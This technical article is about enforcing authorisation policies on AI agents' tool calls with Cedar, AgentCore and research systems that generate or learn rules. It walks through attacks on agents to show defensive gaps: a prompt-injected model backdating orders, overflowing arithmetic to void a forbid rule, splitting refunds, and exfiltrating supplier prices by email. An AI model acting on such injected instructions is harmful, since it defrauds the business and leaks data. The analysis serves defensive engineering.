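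A signed claim contains the data the login system had when it issued the token, so a customer who drops out of the platinum tier at noon may keep the discount until the token expires. A rule can also match a claim too broadly. In AWS's *Policy Integration Examples*, one permit for transfers requires the token's scopes to match the pattern "\*payment:process\*", where each asterisk stands for any text. A scope named "payment:process-test" would also match. Cedar has no regular expressions, the more exact pattern language that programmers would normally use here, so the retailer has to choose scope names that don't contain one another.

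AgentCore generates a *schema* from the descriptions of the connected tools. The schema lists every action and the type of each argument, and these types affect how authors write even simple rules. If the refund tool declares its amount as an integer, "amount < 500" works. If it declares a number with a fractional part, the schema makes the amount a decimal and the rule is invalid, because Cedar compares decimals through functions such as "lessThan". A retailer could avoid decimals by counting in cents, but would then have to change the limit to 50,000. It should also check the currency, because a refund of 490 Kuwaiti dinars passes a limit of 500 but is worth well over a thousand dollars.

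Action names are another source of mistakes. AgentCore builds each one from the names of the connected service and the tool. In *Policy Integration Examples*, the rules refer to a service named "RefundTarget", but the code that sets up the gateway names it "RefundTool". The permit for refunds would therefore match nothing, which the retailer would notice when the first legitimate refund failed. The guide's emergency rule, which forbids all refunds, would also match nothing, but the retailer might not notice until an emergency. Checking the rules against the schema catches the error, because the schema contains no action with the wrong name.

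### Hiding tools that the rules would always refuse

An agent normally requests the list of available tools from the gateway, and the host puts that list in the model's input. Before returning the list, AgentCore removes every tool whose calls the rules would refuse regardless of their arguments. It finds these tools by *partial evaluation*, which means filling in the known parts of a request and simplifying the rules as far as possible. When the agent requests the list, the gateway has the principal, the token's claims and its own identity, and it can try each tool name in turn, so only the arguments are unknown.

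Suppose the customer in the chat belongs to the silver tier. The bulk discount rule requires a platinum tier, an order of at least 50 items and no excluded products. The tier requirement is false, so the whole condition is false for any quantity. If no other rule permits discounts, the gateway leaves the discount tool off the list. The refund permit reduces to "context.input.amount < 500", which could still be true, so the refund tool stays. The gateway leaves off a tool for changing prices because no rule permits it. If the retailer activates an unconditional forbid on refunds, the gateway leaves off the refund tool too.

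Filtering a tool from an agent's list doesn't always stop the agent from trying to call it. An injected message can contain the tool's name, or the model may have seen it in an earlier list from before the rules changed. AWS therefore overstates the protection when it says that an agent can't try to invoke a tool it doesn't know exists. The gateway would still refuse the call, so security depends on the check at the time of the call, and filtering mainly saves the model from useless attempts. Filtering can also make the agent less helpful. A support agent with no refund tool on its list may tell the customer that refunds are impossible when a supervisor could issue one.

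### Four refunds

To enforce the 90-day limit, the retailer adds a forbid to the permit shown earlier:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d"))
    < context.system.now
};
```

The condition adds 90 days to the order date and is true if the result is in the past. The gateway supplies the current time, which is in UTC according to AWS's documentation. AWS uses almost the same pair of rules to show that the order of the rules doesn't matter. With the permit left at "under 500", four requests have these results:

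| Requested refund | Permit: under 500 dollars | Forbid: over 90 days old | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 dollars, order 30 days old | True | False | Allow |
| 120 dollars, order 120 days old | True | True | Deny |
| 640 dollars, order 10 days old | False | False | Deny |
| 120 dollars, no order date | True | Error | Allow |

The 120-day-old order and the 640-dollar refund both end in a refusal, but Cedar reports them differently. With each decision, Cedar returns the rules that determined it. For the old order, it returns the forbid, so the host can tell the agent that the return period is over. For the 640-dollar refund, it returns an empty list, because no rule's conditions were met. If the retailer wants the agent to be able to explain this refusal, it can add a forbid for amounts above 500 dollars. That wouldn't change any of the four decisions, but it would give the host a reason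 to pass on. It would also keep the limit in place if somebody later added a more generous permit.

A more serious problem with the forbid is that the model supplies the order date as an argument, so a misled model can get the 120-day-old order refunded by writing last week's date. AgentCore's mapping has no obvious place for a date from the order database, because the resource is the gateway, the context contains what the model wrote, and rule authors can't define new kinds of object.

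AWS's documentation also doesn't make clear whether the rule works as printed. *Schema constraints* lists only text, whole numbers, decimals and true-or-false values as argument types, so it isn't certain how an order date would become a date that Cedar can add 90 days to. The same page describes the arguments as the only available context, but the time rules in AWS's *Policy authoring guide* use the gateway's clock. A retailer should test the rule on its own gateway before relying on it.

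If the retailer stays with AgentCore, the safest option is for the refund tool itself to look up the order and check its date and owner before paying. If the retailer runs Cedar in its own gateway, it can make the order the resource and attach its owner and date from the database. The 90-day rule then uses a date the model can't set, and a condition such as `resource.owner == principal` restricts refunds to the customer's own orders.

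### When a rule raises an error

The fourth refund goes through because Cedar ignores any rule that raises an error. According to a comment in Cedar's source code, the decision will be "as if the erroring policy did not exist". The formula requires only that no forbid is *true*, which is weaker than requiring every forbid to be *false*. An error in a permit can only take a permission away, so at worst Cedar refuses a legitimate refund. But Cedar is not fail-closed for forbids, because an error in a forbid removes a prohibition, and a permit that is true for the request can then allow it.

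The designers chose this behaviour deliberately. According to Cedar's documentation, if the engine refused a request whenever any rule raised an error, an application that worked well with 100 rules could start refusing everything because of a mistake in the 101st. The concern is reasonable, but refusing on errors would stop every tool only if the faulty rule applied to every tool. A rule about discounts, for example, can't raise an error on a refund, because the engine never reaches its conditions. Wrong refusals are also easier to notice than wrong payments, which is the usual argument for default deny.

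The application can override Cedar's decision. Each response lists the rules that raised errors, and the enforcement point can refuse the call when that list isn't empty. One Cloud Please, a cloud computing blog, suggests this override as an option for developers. A retailer worried about the 101st rule could use it only when the faulty rule is a forbid, since Cedar already handles a faulty permit safely.

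Schema validation is meant to catch this mistake before the rule goes live. The schema records whether each argument is required or optional. If the order date is optional, Cedar's validator rejects the forbid above because its condition uses the date without first testing that it exists. The author then has to add the test `context.input has orderDate`.

Where the author puts this test determines what happens to the fourth refund. The obvious repair is to place it at the front of the "when" condition, so that the rule forbids a refund if the date exists and is too old. The validator accepts this version. But when the date is missing, the condition is now false rather than an error, and Cedar still allows the refund. The repair has removed the error and kept the gap. The retailer should turn the rule around, so that it forbids every refund except one with an acceptable date:

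```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
unless {
  context.input has orderDate &&
  context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d"))
    >= context.system.now
};
```

With no date, the "unless" condition is false, so the forbid rule applies and Cedar refuses the refund. *Policy Integration Examples* uses the same form to require a description on every insurance claim. But the guide's rule for blocking a suspended user has the gap, because it forbids calls only if the token has a username and the username is "suspended-user". A token without a username would pass this rule, although other rules might still refuse the call.

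If the schema makes the order date required, the validator treats the date as always present and accepts the original forbid rule. Cedar's engine doesn't check that the date is there when it makes a decision. According to Cedar's documentation on validation, that check is left to the application by default, although Cedar supplies optional functions for it. So a required field protects the retailer only if the gateway rejects calls that omit it, which is easy to test by sending a refund request without a date.

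Validation can't rule out every error, even for requests that fit the schema. Arithmetic can still overflow, because Cedar stores whole numbers in 64 bits and raises an error if a sum is too large. Suppose the retailer permits refunds under 500 dollars and forbids any where the amount plus postage exceeds 550. A misled model could submit a refund of 400 dollars with postage of about nine quintillion, the largest number that fits. The addition would fail, Cedar would ignore the forbid rule, and the permit rule, which tests only the amount, would allow the call. The payment system would probably reject such a figure, but the retailer shouldn't have to depend on that. A separate rule forbidding postage above 50 dollars needs no addition, so it can't overflow.

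The other cause, a missing record, matters to a retailer that makes the order the resource. If the database lookup fails and the gateway sends the request without the order's record, a condition that uses the order's date raises an error. The "has" test helps here too, because it is false for a record that doesn't exist, as Cutler and colleagues define it. A forbid rule that applies "unless the order has a date and the date is recent" therefore refuses the refund when the lookup fails.

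### How Cedar compares with other rule languages

Cedar's simplicity limits what its rules can express. A rule can test whether a set contains a given value, but it can't go through the items in an order and require each one to cost less than 100 dollars. To enforce that, the retailer's software would have to find the highest price first and put it in the context. This works, but part of the policy is then in ordinary code, where an auditor reading the rules won't see it.

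Rego, the language of the open-source system Open Policy Agent, is more expressive than Cedar. It is based on Datalog, a logic language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. Policy writers can search through data, match complex text patterns and define how rules combine. A retailer could decide that the fraud team's rules override the sales team's except for wholesale customers, whereas in Cedar a forbid always overrides a permit. The disadvantage, as Cutler and colleagues point out, is that Rego has no built-in "allow" or "deny". Policy writers have to define these themselves, and later readers have to work out how they did it.

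Some rules are easier to write in Cedar than in Rego, even though Rego is more expressive. For example, a supervisor might belong to a shop's team, which belongs to a region, which belongs to the national refunds group. Cedar's "in" operator follows this chain automatically. To follow such chains in Rego, Cutler and colleagues called a graph-search function from the standard library. The alternative was to compute all the memberships beforehand.

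Rego's running time is also harder to predict. Cutler and colleagues expect it to be polynomial for typical authorisation rules but exponential in the worst case, and note that small changes to a rule can affect its speed in surprising ways. A rule that takes exponential time could exceed the gateway's time limit, causing a legitimate refund to fail.

The languages differ most in how thoroughly software can analyse their rules. Suppose the retailer replaces two refund rules with one and wants to know whether any decision will change. For valid Cedar rules, the designers translate this question into a logical formula that a solver can, in principle, always settle. The solver either confirms that the two versions agree on every possible request or produces a request on which they differ. Cutler and colleagues claim that no earlier authorisation language had a translation with this guarantee.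 For Datalog, mathematicians have proved that no program can answer the question in every case. A retailer using Rego can test thousands of sample requests and may well find a difference, but it has no general method of showing that none exists.

Palumbo and colleagues presented PCAS, an enforcement system for agents, in February 2026. Its rule language is also derived from Datalog. The negative result concerns Datalog programs in general and may not apply to a language that leaves out some of Datalog's features. How well software can analyse PCAS rules, and how long they can take to run, therefore depends on which features PCAS keeps.

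AWS faced the same trade-off in AgentCore, where rule authors now write in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that can set conditions on an agent's earlier calls. Every valid Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule. But InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's analysis tools don't support the new conditions, so a set of rules that uses them can no longer be formally analysed. AWS gave this as its reason for creating a separate language instead of adding the conditions to Cedar itself.

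Some products, such as the Open Agent Passport with its policy packs, use neither kind of language and store their rules as JSON, a common text format for data. PolicyLayer sells such a product, and its blog post *AWS just made the case for deterministic policy at the MCP gateway* expresses one refund limit in both Cedar and PolicyLayer's own JSON format to show that the two can enforce the same decision. This is plausible for a single limit. The passport's rules are simple enough to evaluate in one pass through the list, and they should be easy to analyse if somebody builds a tool to do it.

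JSON specifies only how to lay out the text. The vendor's engine determines which rule takes precedence, whether a missing value counts as zero and what happens after an error, so two rule packs that look alike can produce different decisions. A retailer choosing between them should send each engine a refund request with no order date and check whether it is approved.

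## Producing the rules and checking them before use

The retailer's two refund limits took several attempts to state correctly in Cedar, and a full returns policy might contain dozens of such limits. Some vendors and research groups now have a language model write the rules from instructions in ordinary language, which saves work, but the model can get the permissions wrong. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, places this step at the start of an agent's workflow, before identity, enforcement and the control of data flows. A mistake here therefore affects every later stage, and the decision point will consistently apply a rule even if it is wrong.

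### From instructions to draft rules

In Amazon's AgentCore, an administrator describes in plain language which tools an agent may call and under what conditions. AgentCore generates a schema from the tool descriptions. A language model drafts Cedar rules using the names in that schema, and Cedar's validator checks the draft against it. A second program, Cedar Analysis, looks for logical faults such as a condition that no request can meet. Errors go back to the model, which revises the rules. AWS says this loop significantly improves the rules' accuracy but publishes no figures for it.

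Neither check compares the draft with the administrator's instructions. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) adds a second model to make that comparison. Gemini 3 Pro drafts the rules from the agent's system prompt, its tool definitions and the organisation's policy documents. Cedar's own tools check the draft, and Gemini 3 Pro gets up to three retries with the error messages. Gemini 2.5 Flash then uses a rubric to judge, in two passes, whether the rules match the meaning of the documents.

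Suppose the retailer gives such a pipeline the sentence "Refund at most 500 dollars". A first draft might test `context.input.total`, which the validator rejects because the refund tool's argument is named "amount". A second draft might use the right name but write "<" where the policy needs "<=". That draft is valid Cedar with no logical fault, so it passes the deterministic checks. The judging model may catch the error, but it may also miss it because it is the same kind of system as the one that wrote the draft.

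### What a solver can prove about the rules

Cedar Analysis uses a solver that can compare two versions of a Cedar rule set. The same solver can also search for a request with a given property, or prove that none exists, even among requests that nobody would think to test.

AWS gives an example of each of these mistakes:

| Mistake | Example | Question for the solver |
|---|---|---|
| A permit never applies | The customer's tier must be both gold and platinum | Does any request satisfy the permit? |
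| A permit allows everything | The quantity must be at least 100, or below 100 | Does any request for this action fail the permit? |
| A forbid cancels a permit | A permit covers gold customers' refunds under 100 dollars, and a forbid covers gold and platinum refunds under 500 | Does any request satisfy the permit and escape the forbid? |
| An edit widens access | A new condition appears in an "unless" clause | Does any request pass the new rules and fail the old ones? |

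In the first example, the author wrote "and" but meant "or". The mistake in the third is harder to spot because each rule looks reasonable alone. But every refund under 100 dollars is also under 500, and in Cedar a forbid always overrides a permit, so the permit has no effect.

AgentCore analyses the whole rule set again when someone attaches it to a gateway, and the attachment fails if it finds an error. This check might also block a rule that the retailer wants, such as an emergency rule that forbids all refunds, because that rule deliberately cancels the refund permit. The retailer should therefore try attaching the emergency rule before an emergency.

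### An added condition that widens access

The edit in the last row concerns a bulk discount. The original permit covers orders of at least 50 items unless they include a limited-edition product. The new version adds a second condition to the exception:

```
when { context.input.orderQuantity >= 50 }
unless {
  context.input.productTypes.containsAny(["limited_edition"]) &&
  context.input.orderQuantity > 200
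};
```

An author who adds a condition may expect the rule to become stricter. To see what happens, let *q* be the quantity and let *L* mean that the order includes a limited-edition product. The two versions are then

*old ⟺ q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬L*

*new ⟺ q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(L ∧ q > 200)*

The second half of the new rule is true if the order has no limited-edition product or if the quantity is 200 or less. The new rule therefore allows everything the old one did, and also

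*new ∧ ¬old ⟺ L ∧ 50 ≤ q ≤ 200*

In AWS's example, an order for 73 limited-edition items gets a discount under the edited rules that it didn't get before. Cedar Analysis reports that the edited rules are "more permissive" for bulk discounts and "equivalent" for refunds, which the edit didn't change.

Adding a condition to a permit's "when" clause or a forbid's "unless" clause can only narrow access, while adding one to a permit's "unless" clause or a forbid's "when" clause can only widen it. People reading a long rule set easily lose track of which effect a condition has, but the solver handles both correctly.

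The formulas alone can't show whether the edit is a mistake, because they are the same whatever the sales team intended. The rule is right if the team wanted to open the discount to modest orders of limited editions, but wrong if it wanted to protect limited editions more strictly.

### Generated rules for medical records

Mondl and colleagues tested their pipeline on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that read and update electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so for *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), Hong, She and colleagues had language models write one with 88 rules. GPT-5.2 drafted 50 of them from a description of the agent's job and tools. The other 38 came from an automated hazard analysis that produced 5,138 candidates, which Hong and colleagues sampled and condensed. They judged 31 of the 88 rules to be out of scope, for example because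 a rule only stated a fact or required something the tools couldn't do. They thought conventional software checks could enforce 34 of the remaining 57.

Mondl and colleagues gave the same policy to their pipeline and replayed recorded runs, or *trajectories*, through the resulting Cedar rules. The recordings covered ordinary tasks and adversarial prompts that try to make the agent break the policy. In the "raw" condition, the agent sent web requests directly to the records system. In the others, it used tools with defined arguments, with or without the guardrails Hong and colleagues had coded by hand.

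| Tasks | Condition | Runs that broke the hand-coded rules | Runs Cedar blocked | Blocked among runs containing a write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Raw | 39.0% | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary | Defined tools | 23.0% | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary | Tools and guardrails | 0.0% | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial | Raw | 78.0% | 36 of 50 | 34 of 34 |
| Adversarial | Defined tools | 62.0% | 41 of 50 | 33 of 33 |
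| Adversarial | Tools and guardrails | 0.0% | 42 of 49 | 32 of 32 |

Cedar's block rate is higher than the violation rate in four rows but lower in both raw conditions (30.3% against 39.0%, and 72% against 78%). Mondl and colleagues say it is consistently higher, because their rules cover more of the policy than the hand-coded version, in which they count only 23 rules. In the second row, 94 of the 173 blocked runs contained no write, although they say Cedar can't block such runs. Some of their rules, such as a limit of 50 records per query, also apply to reads.

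The 89 out of 89 came from ordinary tasks in which nobody was attacking the agent. Two Cedar rules refuse every write until the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has confirmed it. Each fired 416 times over the replays, more than any other rule. The written policy asks for this confirmation, so refusing an unconfirmed write is correct under the policy. But a single rule forbidding all writes would also have scored 89 out of 89, and 34 out of 34 on the adversarial tasks. The scores therefore show that the rules apply to writes, but not that the rules distinguish proper writes from improper ones.

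A replay also can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, because the recorded agent never received one. A live agent might have asked the doctor to confirm and then finished the task, or it might have given up. Mondl and colleagues state that they measured coverage of the policy, not the agent's usefulness. They also warn that overly narrow rules lead developers to switch protection off.

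Even the rules' coverage of the written policy is hard to establish. The appendix lists 39 forbid rules, of which 19 cite the policy, but Mondl and colleagues don't say how many of the 88 written rules those 19 enforce. The other 20 cite the code of Hong and colleagues' tool server, and Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed them separately to make the comparison fair.

Reading the printed rules reveals problems that the block rates don't show. One rule, transcribed from the server code, refuses any order for a medical service with a priority other than "stat", meaning immediate. Another refuses "stat" unless the user has asked for urgency. Together they refuse every order marked "routine". A solver looking for contradictions would find none, because urgent orders and orders with no stated priority can still pass. Mondl and colleagues label the first rule as a requirement of the benchmark and not of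 the written policy, but a hospital that copied the rule set would get both rules.

The rules also start with a permit that allows every action. This overrides Cedar's default deny, so only the forbid rules can block an action. Several forbid rules apply only if there is a session record. The two confirmation rules check the same value in that record, but if the record is missing, one blocks the write and the other has no effect. If the pipeline had produced only the second rule, a gateway that failed to supply the record would have allowed unconfirmed writes.

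### Fixing the target before writing the rules

A search for general faults cannot distinguish a refund limit of 5,000 dollars from one of 500. To tell which limit is wrong, the solver needs a formal statement of what this particular retailer wants. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds such a statement first and has a reviewer approve it piece by piece.

The statement consists of *floors*, which describe requests the finished rules must allow, and *ceilings*, which bound what they may allow. For the retailer, a floor might contain every refund of up to 500 dollars on the customer's own order from the last 90 days. A ceiling might exclude any refund above 500 dollars. If *q* is the set of all refund requests, *L* the requests in some floor, *U* the requests within every ceiling and *sem(P)* the requests that the rules *P* allow, the solver checks that

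*L ⊆ sem(P) ∩ q ⊆ U*

The policy document doesn't specify whether to permit requests between the floors and the ceilings. If it doesn't state whether its list of permitted cases is complete, the system asks the reviewer. If the list is complete, the floors and ceilings are equal, and the rules must permit exactly the listed cases.

The model first proposes a schema, then a map of which requests each sentence constrains, and then one short Cedar condition per sentence. The reviewer, who can be a person or another model, sees each condition in plain English beside its source sentence. Software combines the approved conditions into floors and ceilings and freezes them. The model writes the rules only after this step. If a draft allows something outside a ceiling, the software sends back a "repair packet" containing the request and an instruction to tighten the rules. If the draft refuses something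 in a floor, the instruction is to loosen them. If 20 attempts fail, which is the default limit, the system returns no rules.

Telling the model which way to change its output seems to help. On 100 tasks with ready-made targets, GPT-5.5 met the target in 85 when it saw only the schema and the prose. It met 94 when given the verifier's ordinary error messages and further attempts, and all 100 when given repair packets.

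Those tasks test whether a model can meet a target, but not whether the target is right. To test that, Vatsa and colleagues built 200 cases, each with a reference policy. AutoCedar's rules allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model, GPT-6-Luna, wrote the rules directly. Neither method was given the reference policy. Three of AutoCedar's runs didn't finish, and the other 19 produced rules that passed every check but were wrong because the target was wrong. In 17 of those 19, the floors required access that the reference policy denies, so most of the errors were the dangerous kind that grant too much access.

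Such an error can start in the schema. In the paper's running example, a musician's policy document says that band members may download any track of her new album. If the schema only gives each user a role, the rule becomes "the user's role is band member", and members of any band can download the album. A correct schema has to link the track to its album, the album to its band and the band to its members. Vatsa and colleagues point out that no later check can detect this mistake, because every later check uses the same schema. The retailer would have the same problem if its schema recorded that someone is a customer but not which orders are theirs.

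A reviewer might catch this, but there is little evidence on human reviewers. In a blinded study, 14 people preferred AutoCedar's output to directly generated rules in 82 of 98 answers. However, they judged finished rules and did not approve conditions one at a time, as a reviewer would.

### Training a model to write correct rules

AutoCedar needs a target and several model calls for each set of rules. *RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) examines whether a small model can learn to write correct Cedar in one attempt. Vatsa and Eiers also worked on AutoCedar, which supplied the floors and ceilings for RAISE's training and grading.

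Large commercial models usually write policies with valid syntax, but most of those policies fail at least one check. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar for 97.9% of 375 test scenarios but passed every check in only 33.6%. Claude Opus 5 wrote valid Cedar every time and passed every check in 30.7%. One requirement in the dataset lets finance managers make payments only in business hours and only for approved invoices, but drops the approval condition when the manager is on the company network. A natural way to write this exception is as a separate permit for requests from the network, but that permit also allows payments at midnight because it doesn't restrict the time.

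Zhou and colleagues first trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on 4,386 verified examples, which raised its success rate from 2.7% to 42.9%. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. When all of the model's attempts at a scenario failed, the software gave it a description of a failed check and, where possible, a request that exposed the fault. The model then tried again. After this training, its success rate was 46.9%, and a larger model trained in the same way reached 48.0%. Both did better than the commercial models but still failed more than half the time.

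The comparison favours the trained models because the test scenarios came from the same 44 domains and pipeline as their training data. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the models may therefore have learned how that pipeline resolves ambiguous sentences. The success rate also depends heavily on the test set, since direct generation matched the reference in 66% of AutoCedar's 200 cases.

Two smaller experiments in the paper might be more useful to a retailer. In one, Zhou and colleagues gave the model from the first training stage its failed checks and example requests and asked it to repair its rules. Its success rate rose from 42.9% to 64.0%, while telling it only that it had failed added two points. In the other, they trained the small model on 1,024 cases from a single made-up organisation with a fixed schema, and its success on new combinations of that organisation's rules rose from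 7.8% to 94.9%. But few retailers have a thousand verified examples of their own policy, and making them would involve much of the work the model is supposed to save.

### Rules learned from the agent's behaviour

A company with no written policy could try to infer one from what its agent normally does. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) records an agent's tool calls during a staging period in which users give it only legitimate tasks. It builds a graph of which tool followed which and groups similar inputs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then condenses each group into text patterns. Once the agent is in service, AgentGuardian allows a call if its place in the sequence appears in the graph, its inputs fit a learned pattern, and it meets limits such as time of day.

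One test used a research assistant and an IT support agent, with rules learned from 60 ordinary tasks for each. On new tasks, the rules caught 18 of 20 misleading inputs and wrongly blocked 8 of 80 ordinary ones. Another six ordinary tasks failed because the agent's model invented file names or chose irrelevant tools, and the rules flagged these calls too. With only 20 misleading inputs, the true miss rate could be well above or below the observed 10%.

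One learned rule in the paper restricts which files the research assistant may read:

```
\./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt
```

Abaev and colleagues describe this pattern as limiting the agent to text files in the folders "Cars" and "AI". But the vertical bars separate three alternatives, and the third matches any run of characters without a space, so the pattern also accepts "./HR/salaries.txt". Software could detect this error by checking whether the pattern accepts any path outside the two folders, but only if someone had first specified that the agent must stay within them.

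Learned rules are also limited by what happens during the staging period. The retailer's test customers would presumably ask about their own orders, and the software would learn only that order numbers have four digits, a pattern that the fraudster's order 7731 also fits. A legitimate request that nobody made during staging may fail. Abaev and colleagues recognise both dangers and call automatic rule generation the main bottleneck in their approach.

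### Why a proof stops short of intent

A solver compares formal statements with one another, so someone has to translate a written policy before the solver can use it. "No refund above 500 dollars passes" is easy to formalise, and the solver can prove it for every possible request. But the solver can't check whether the finance director who wrote the policy meant 500 dollars per refund or per customer. If the translation is wrong, the rule will be wrong even though the proof is valid, as in AutoCedar's 19 failures.

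The terms in a rule also get their meaning from software that the solver doesn't examine. One Cedar rule in Mondl and colleagues' paper blocks a prescription unless a flag shows that the user has confirmed reviewing the patient's allergies. A solver can prove that no prescription passes without the flag. But separate code sets the flag by looking for words such as "checked", "verified" or "none" in the user's messages, so a doctor's remark about something else might set it. The 90-day rule has the same weakness if the model supplies the order date.

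Rule writers sometimes change a policy's meaning on purpose so that software can enforce it. In another benchmark, an airline's policy tells the agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Software can't reliably decide what counts as asking, so Hong and colleagues suggest, as one option, blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This rule is precise and compliance with it can be proved, but it would also block compensation for a passenger who writes that the airline should pay for her hotel.

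The retailer can make such mistakes easier to find. Someone other than the author of the rules could write down a few properties that must always hold, such as no refund above 500 dollars and no refund on another customer's order, and the solver could check every new version against them. The returns staff could decide a few dozen sample requests by hand, including one for exactly 500 dollars and one on the ninetieth day, and compare their answers with Cedar's. The retailer could then test the rules on real traffic without enforcing them. The solver's counterexamples also help, because a sales manager who can't read Cedar can still say whether an order for 73 limited-edition items should get the bulk discount.

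## Calls that cannot be judged one at a time

The enforcement software applies the rules described so far to each call separately, using the call's arguments and the facts it looks up for that call. Some harm comes only from a combination of calls that each pass the rules.

Suppose a customer wants a refund on a 1,900-dollar sofa. Refunds over 500 dollars need a supervisor's approval, but the model proposes four smaller refunds on the same order.

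| Call | Amount | At most 500 dollars? | Total paid on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | Yes | 480 |
| 2 | 480 | Yes | 960 |
| 3 | 480 | Yes | 1,440 |
| 4 | 460 | Yes | 1,900 |

Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so it evaluates the fourth refund as if the first three had never happened.

The second failure involves two tools. Suppose the agent may read files on the retailer's shared drive and may send email. A hidden instruction in an attachment leads to three calls:

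1. `read_file("returns-policy.txt")`, which a rule on files permits
2. `read_file("supplier-prices.csv")`, which the same rule permits
3. `send_email(to: "sales@rival.example")`, with the prices in the message, which a rule on email permits

A rule that lets the agent email only the customer in the chat would stop the third call, but not if the customer is the one who wants the prices. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that inspecting either step alone cannot reveal this kind of violation, because it is a property of the sequence. Such violations may also be common. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities needed more than one tool.

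### Running totals

The remedy for split refunds is to keep a total and give it to the decision point with each request. If the retailer runs its own gateway, the Cedar rule could be:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.refundedOnOrder + context.input.amount <= 500
};
```

The gateway takes "refundedOnOrder" from the payment records, so the model can't change it. The first sofa refund of 480 passes, and the second fails because it would bring the total to 960. An overflow would be harmless here because the addition is in a permit.

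The retailer has to choose what to add up. A total per chat resets when the customer opens a new chat. A total per order still allows 500 dollars on each of ten orders, so the retailer may want a second total per customer and a third for everything the agent pays out in a day.

If the model proposes two refunds of 300 dollars at the same moment, the gateway may read a total of zero for both and allow both. To prevent this, it has to check the total and add the new amount in one indivisible step, then subtract the amount if the payment fails. This is difficult for systems that monitor many agents at once. Kaptein and colleagues describe one whose shared record updates with a short delay, and they accept that it may miss violations when many agents run at the same time.

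### A short summary of the task so far

A total is one example of a value that the software carries from call to call. Kaptein and colleagues generalise this by defining a policy as a function of four inputs:

*πⱼ(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]*

*A* is the agent, *P* is the path of steps it has taken, *s* is the action it proposes next and *Σ* is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would violate policy *j*. An ordinary tool permission also fits this form, but depends only on the agent and the type of action.

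The shared record is needed to detect violations that two agents cause together, because it covers both of them. For example, a bank may have one agent working for the advisers on a confidential deal and another for the traders, with a rule against sharing information between the two groups. If the first agent delegates a task to the second, each may stay within its own permissions while the answer combines both groups' data.

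Some tasks take thousands of steps, so rereading the whole path before each call would be slow. Instead, the software keeps a *state vector* for each task, a few values that it updates after every step. These might be the highest sensitivity of any data read, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps taken. After the two file reads above, the vector might hold a sensitivity of 3 on a scale up to 4, no approval, and two steps.

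The model then proposes the email. One of the paper's sample policies gives any external message a score equal to the highest sensitivity divided by the top of the scale, here 3/4 or 0.75. Another gives a score that rises with the number of steps. With a limit of 20 steps, it is 2/20 or 0.1. The software combines the scores with the formula

*v = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − πⱼ)*

For the email, this is 1 − 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.775. Depending on the organisation's thresholds, the software lets the call through, pauses for a hint or a human decision, or blocks the call and ends the task.

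Kaptein and colleagues describe *v* as the probability that the action violates at least one policy, which is true only if the policies' violations are independent. If two policies each score the same email 0.5 for the same reason, the combined score is 0.75, though the real probability may still be 0.5. Small scores also accumulate, so twenty policies at 0.05 each produce 0.64. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that a new policy can push the total high enough to interrupt useful tasks. They recommend starting with a *dry run*, in which the software evaluates the rules on live traffic and logs the decisions without enforcing them.

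The formula causes less trouble in ordinary use, because Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies to return only 0 or 1. A single 1 makes the combined score 1, so such a policy works like a forbid in Cedar. Scores between 0 and 1 are harder to defend, because the paper reports no experiments and nobody has yet compared the scores with actual violation rates. For that second reason, the software it describes, from Kaptein and Khan's company Kyvvu, treats them as signs of severity. A score of 0.775 should not be read as a 77.5% chance of a leak.

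Compressing the path can also discard information that a rule needs. Another sample policy blocks external actions by high-risk agents until a human approval appears in the path. If the vector records only whether an approval occurred, approving a harmless email at step 3 also allows the agent to send the price list at step 9. The vector should instead store a hash of the approved call.

### Labels that rise when the agent reads sensitive data

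Schneider and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, build their design around the sensitivity of what an agent has read. Every file or database record has one of four labels, which in rising order are Public, Internal, Confidential and Restricted. It may also have a flag that prohibits sending it outside the organisation. The session has a label *C* and a flag *φ* of its own. When the agent reads a resource with label *Cᵣ* and flag *φᵣ*, the software updates both:

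*C ← max(C, Cᵣ)*

*φ ← max(φ, φᵣ)*

Neither value can fall during the session. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent reads public documents and then queries salary data, which is Confidential and has the flag. The query succeeds, which raises the session's label to Confidential and sets its flag. When the agent then tries to upload a file to an outside service, the software blocks the upload and ends the session. With suitable labels, the same mechanism would stop the email of supplier prices, whatever the model wrote in it.

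The design also includes a check before the session starts, which compares the policies of all the tools the agent requests. In *clearance mode*, every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data that any of them handles, so a web client rated Public can't share a session with a Confidential database. *Taint mode* drops that requirement but still keeps anything above Public away from tools that can send data out. Schneider and colleagues tried every combination of 16 policies, which together govern 32 tools.

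| Combination | Number | Refused in clearance mode | Refused in taint mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 95 (79.2%) | 51 (42.5%) |
| Triples of policies | 560 | 535 (95.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |

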